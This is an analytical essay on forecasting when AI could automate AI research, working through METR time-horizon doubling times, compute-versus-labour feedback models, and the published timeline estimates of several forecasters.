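Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten, meaning that each researcher would do in a day what used to take ten days. This is more useful than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models.

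The estimate depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight, which would change the range from 4–9 to roughly 3–5. If labour had only a third of the weight, the range would be 8–27. The staff's reports are weak evidence for the specific figure of ten, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

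Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and its speed doubles again after each year's worth of progress at the old pace. The first year's worth then takes six months, the second takes three months, and the third takes six weeks. This is the earlier series with T at six months and d at 50%, so the whole process ends within 12 months.

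The example assumes that every gain in capability speeds up research by the same factor. That won't happen if researchers run short of compute for experiments, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if some tasks still need people. The cost of running AI could also become a limit. dprkay notes that by mid-August, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers were going through about $7,500 worth a day at list prices, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, it can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

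### How horizon growth enters the feedback loop

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional compute or human researchers. Such acceleration requires improvements in both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research AI gets done per unit of compute on those tasks.

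Neither making AI more efficient nor having it take on more tasks is enough by itself. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the tasks that only people can do will delay the rest of the research. If it takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same amount of compute has to cover more work.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate the growth in capability, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Tadepalli also assumes that the share of working time spent on tasks longer than h is proportional to h^(−k), and estimates k = 1.31 from human times on 96 of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people still did half of the work, one doubling would cut their share to 20%, a second to 8% and a third to about 3%.

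The feedback loop sustains itself only if the returns to research are above one for both capability and efficiency. In other words, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than pay for the next. The return for capability is:

k × s × g / ((1 − σ) × R)

In this formula, g is the growth rate of the horizon and s is the share of that growth from better software. R is the growth rate of research labour, and σ measures how easily work on some research tasks can make up for a lack of work on others. With Tadepalli's central values, the return is about 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency.

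Tadepalli then varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of 200,000 simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability that it will happen. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

The exact doubling time of the task horizon matters very little to whether acceleration can sustain itself. The central calculation uses METR's figure of 131 days. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead, the return for capability would still be about 2.1, and it would fall below one only if doubling took more than about 15 months. Knowing the horizon's growth rate exactly would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether acceleration can sustain itself, but knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%.

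The conversion from horizon to automated work is the weakest step in the forecast. METR chose its tasks to test AI, so their mix of lengths may differ from that of AI research. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for k, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. The calculation also accounts only for task length, although some short research tasks need judgment that agents lack.

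Tadepalli leaves out the possibility that compute for training or experiments limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues make nearly the opposite simplification by treating compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms. The truth is probably in between, with AI labour speeding up research until experiments become the main constraint.

### How soon a break would show

A change in the doubling time is hard to see at first because the old and new trends start from the same point. If the doubling time changes from T₁ months to T₂, the trends move one doubling apart after this many months:

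T₁ × T₂ / |T₁ − T₂|

One doubling is a useful distance because the error bar on a single model is usually about that size. The next table starts from a doubling time of four months.

| New doubling time | Time until the trends are one doubling apart |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 9 months |
| 8 months | 8 months |

Analysts would detect a break somewhat sooner if several models all differed from the old trend in the same direction. But they also have to estimate the old trend and the date of the break, which takes more data. Most plausible changes would therefore take six months to a year to detect, and only a dramatic speed-up would be detectable within a few months.

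Saturation makes slowdowns especially hard to detect. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 61 hours. After a slowdown, the old trend can be ruled out only once its projection is above the top of the interval, which here is 2.3 doublings above the estimate. With an interval this wide, that would take about 19 months if the doubling time went from four months to eight. A speed-up is easier to detect because the bottom of the interval is only 1.2 doublings below the estimate. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, a report on the Opus 4.6 result, noted that progress might be speeding up but could just as easily be slowing down.

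METR's longer tasks should narrow these intervals, but changing the task suite can also change the measured slope of the trend, as it did in January 2026. METR could avoid some of the confusion between changes in the suite and changes in the trend by testing a few older models on every new suite.

A change in the trend can take a long time to detect. The 2024 acceleration became clear in METR's data only in January 2026, and Epoch AI's two estimates of when it began are six months apart. Epoch AI had also extended its ECI data back to March 2022, which gave it about two years of results from before the acceleration.

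Internal data can reveal a change sooner, but even insiders may disagree about when it happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Revenue figures come out sooner than horizon measurements, but they can be misleading. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic's rising share of the total therefore sped up overall growth, without either company having to grow faster.

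## Calculating a date and seeing what moves it

If the doubling time stays constant, a single formula gives the forecast date:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold horizon / present horizon)

The start is the date when the best models had the present horizon, and the logarithm is the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold. For example, if the threshold is eight times the present horizon, three doublings remain, which take a year at four months each. Assuming that every doubling takes the same time is a simplification, since Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings take much less improvement than others, and the trend may also speed up or slow down.

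### The calculation in 2025 and in 2026

In February 2025 the best model measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of one hour. A work-month is 167 hours, so reaching a horizon that long takes log₂(167), or 7.4, doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 52 months, which gives a date of June 2029. At 4.3 months, the rate METR found on TH1.1 for models since 2023, the date is October 2027. At the 3.6 months that Faisal reported in November 2026, it is May 2027.

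The starting horizon was uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, which shifts the forecast based on a seven-month doubling time by about six months in either direction.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours. A work-month is 4.2 times as long, or 2.1 doublings away. The horizon would reach that length in April 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in November 2027 if it doubles every seven. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings away, which gives May 2028 or December 2029. Counting from November 20, when METR published the result, instead of September would make all four dates nearly three months later.

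If task length doubles every 3.6 months, the new starting point hardly changes the date for a work-month, because the frontier grew at about that rate. If it doubles every seven months, the new starting point brings the date forward by 19 months, because the frontier grew as much in 18 months as the seven-month trend predicted for 37. Even a forecaster who kept assuming a seven-month doubling time would therefore have had to revise the date by 19 months.

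### How much each input matters

The table starts from 40 hours in September 2026 and changes the assumptions.

| Assumption | Doublings left | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month at 50% success, no discount for real work | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| Same, but the present horizon is really 20 hours | 3.1 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| One work-month at 80% success (horizon five times shorter) | 4.4 | December 2027 | March 2029 |
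| One work-month with a tenfold error in any factor | 5.4 | April 2028 | October 2029 |
| One work-year at 50% success | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| One work-month with the 18-fold gap from OpenAI's data | 6.2 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| One work-year at 80% success | 8.0 | January 2029 | April 2031 |
| One work-year at 80% success, with a tenfold discount | 11.3 | January 2030 | April 2033 |

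The threshold, the adjustment for the success rate and the discount for real work all go inside the logarithm, so a tenfold error in any of them adds 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the fast rate and 23 months at the slow one. The delay is the same however close the horizon already is to the threshold.

An error in the doubling time has less effect as the horizon approaches the threshold, because it applies to fewer doublings. In February 2025, assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 made the forecast date for a work-month horizon 25 months later. The same choice now makes it seven months later. The doubling time stopped being the more important of these uncertainties in late 2025, when the frontier reached a horizon of roughly five hours, about five doublings below the threshold.

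Changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.3 moves the forecast date for work-month tasks by six weeks, so settling which is right no longer helps much. Better evidence on how agents do at real research would improve that forecast far more. The doubling time still matters for work-year tasks, where changing it from 3.6 months to seven moves the date by 19 months.

The 40-hour figure is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler considered a factor of 2.3 for errors in the human times, and an error that large in the 40-hour figure would move the date by four to eight months.

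### Combining the uncertainties

To simulate the forecast, the forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of values for each input. A computer then draws one value for each input and uses the formula to calculate a date. After thousands of repetitions, the middle date is the median forecast, and the range containing the central 80% of dates is the 80% interval. This gives a more reasonable upper limit than using the most pessimistic value of every input, which gives a date that is much too late because the inputs are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction.

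Kwa and colleagues tested how noise in their data affected the date they forecast for a one-month horizon. For each source of error, they made 10,000 random changes to the data and recalculated the date. To represent errors in their estimates of how long tasks take people, for instance, they multiplied every task's length by a random factor drawn from the spread they had observed between people. Their simulation gave little weight to doubling times much longer than eight months, which is why their interval for the date was so narrow.

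A simulation that also covers the threshold and the real-work discount is small enough to work by hand if each input has only three values. Suppose these are all equally likely:

- a doubling time of 3.6, 4.5 or seven months
- a threshold of one work-month, three work-months or one work-year
- a real-work discount of one (no discount), three or ten

All 27 combinations keep the success rate at 50%. The waits range from seven to 63 months after September 2026, with a median of 25 months, or October 2028. Leaving out the three shortest and three longest waits narrows the range to between October 2027 and January 2030.

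In this example, the threshold and discount together affect the date more than the doubling time does, so they are more useful to study. With the doubling time fixed at 4.5 months, the waits range from nine to 40 months. With the threshold and discount fixed at their middle values, the waits range from 19 to 37 months. I chose these values only to illustrate the method, and different ranges would give different dates.

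### Counting each gap only once

Simulations count a difficulty twice when two inputs allow for it. For example, some forecasters want a long horizon on METR's tasks because those tasks are tidier than research. A forecaster who chose a work-year threshold for that reason has already allowed for messiness and shouldn't apply a real-work discount as well. In the 27 combinations, removing the discount whenever the threshold is a work-year cuts the longest wait from 63 months to 49, though the median falls by only about a month.

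It is also easy to adjust for the success rate twice. Naam's ratios imply an OpenAI horizon of about 12 minutes, which is already for 80% success. Starting from 12 minutes, a work-month is 9.7 doublings away, which would take until July 2029 at 3.6 months per doubling. Dividing the 12 minutes by five to allow for 80% success would wrongly add another eight to 16 months.

The threshold and the starting horizon also have to be measured in the same kind of worker's hours. If OpenAI's task lengths are for researchers who know the project, a threshold in newcomers' hours is too long for a forecast that starts from OpenAI's horizon, because newcomers take longer to do the same task.

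Other inputs are distinct but share a source of error. If the human times for METR's longest tasks are twice the true ones, the present horizon halves to 20 hours, and recent growth was also slower than it looked. Halving the horizon alone moves the fast forecast for a work-month from April to August 2027. Also lengthening the doubling time to 4.2 months, to reflect the slower growth, moves it to late September. A simulation should therefore draw the error in the human times first and calculate both the horizon and the doubling time from it.

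### Published dates for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues give two ranges around their mid-2029 estimate for work-month tasks: mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion. The shorter range matches the two-year width of their 80% interval. Using only the 2024–2025 trend, they put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. They trusted this forecast less, but it now looks like the better one.

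A more recent calculation comes from a study of whether companies will use agents to build software they now buy. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted straight lines to METR's frontier horizons on a logarithmic scale. They used models released through April 2026 and left out those with horizons above 16 hours. The fits gave these dates:

| Milestone | Fit since 2023 | Fit since 2019 |
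|---|---|---|
| Work-week, 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Work-month, 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Work-month, 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work-year, 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

The interval for the September 2027 date is April 2027 to February 2028. It comes from resampling the models 10,000 times, so it includes uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of tasks.

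Malo and colleagues also tested how well such a line predicts. They fitted a line to only the frontier models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025, then compared it with the eight frontier models METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median was 3.6 times as long, or almost two doublings ahead.

METR's November result is also a test of the fit since 2023. That fit gave December 2026 as the date when agents could complete tasks that take a work-week, and GPT-6 Astra reached that length up to three months earlier. The fit since 2019 gave a date about a year too late. METR measured Astra on a different task suite, so the close agreement with the fit since 2023 may be partly luck.

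The formula gives April 2027, five months earlier than the September 2027 date from Malo and colleagues. About three of those months come from the earlier arrival at 40 hours, and a little over one comes from using a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 129 days.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

Until mid-2026, the AI Futures Project based its forecasts for the Automated Coder on METR's horizon. In April, it moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Besides lowering the required horizon, Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5.

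From the same inputs, the constant-doubling formula gives dates one to two years later than the published medians, probably mainly because doublings get faster in the project's model. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours in February 2026. Kokotajlo's threshold of one work-year was 10.7 doublings away, which at four months each would take until August 2029. Lifland's threshold of 125 work-years was 17.7 doublings away, which at 4.5 months each would take until September 2032.

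Some of the disagreement between the two forecasters comes from outside the model's explicit inputs. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference outside the model was intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. The date formula still works if uplift minus one replaces the horizon. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of two, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from one to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a present uplift of 1.2 the date would be May 2029, and with four it would be September 2027.

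Kokotajlo found it striking that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The group's dates changed again in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They describe this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

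Most of their methods don't use time horizons. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from filtering the AI Futures Model. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, a figure based on their reading of METR's assessment. Three months before, even the most aggressive version of the model had given that less than a 4% chance, so the February date reflects an unusual, fast-moving minority of simulations. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

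The forecast therefore depends heavily on one estimate. At the bottom of METR's plausible range, AI itself would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### A model that avoids time horizons

Thomas Kwa left the horizon out of the simplified model that METR published in February 2026 because he thought the horizon was too poorly defined to show whether its doublings are getting faster.

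Kwa's model instead follows f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. It assumes that:

log(f/(1−f)) = v × log(effective compute) + constant

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and v is how readily better AI turns into more automation. People work only on the tasks AI can't do. As f rises, they can concentrate on fewer tasks, so algorithms improve faster and f rises further. But good ideas get harder to find, which slows the process.

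The median forecast for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, though Kwa's note gives both the middle and the end of that year. The inputs are educated guesses. Slow automation and fast-diminishing returns to research delay the date most.

A rough calculation shows how much the date depends on the milestone. Kwa's range for f in January 2026 was 25% to 50%, and the range for 1/v was 1.5 to 4.2. At the midpoints, reaching 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa puts annual growth at 2.6-fold for computing power and fivefold for efficiency, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that pace never changed, reaching 99% would take 5.7 years, until late 2031, while reaching 90% would take only three, until January 2029.

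In this model, 90% automation makes researchers ten times as productive, because people have a tenth of the tasks left. A tenfold increase is METR's own threshold for dangerous acceleration. Requiring 99% automation instead of 90% therefore adds nearly three years to the wait in Kwa's forecast.

### Why the dates differ

The published forecasts refer to different achievements, so their dates can't simply be averaged.

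| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Month-long software tasks, 50% success | Mid-2029 | Seven-month doubling time |
| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | Same | September 2027 or November 2028 | Trend since 2023 or since 2019 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | 80% horizon of one year or 125 years, with accelerating doublings |
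| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development | 2032 | Growth in effective compute, no horizon |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic |

The first two rows use the same milestone and method, so they differ because of newer data and the choice of trend. The last two differ more, although both concern research as a whole. Kwa chose conservative assumptions and did not yet have evidence that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, while the November forecast depends mainly on that evidence.

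By the date formula, if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, at the end of 2027 it will be about 870 hours (five work-months) at 50% success and about one work-month at 80% success. For a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, either an 80% horizon of one work-month must be enough to replace the best human researchers, or the horizon must grow considerably faster. In April, Kokotajlo set the threshold for coding alone at an 80% horizon 12 times as long.
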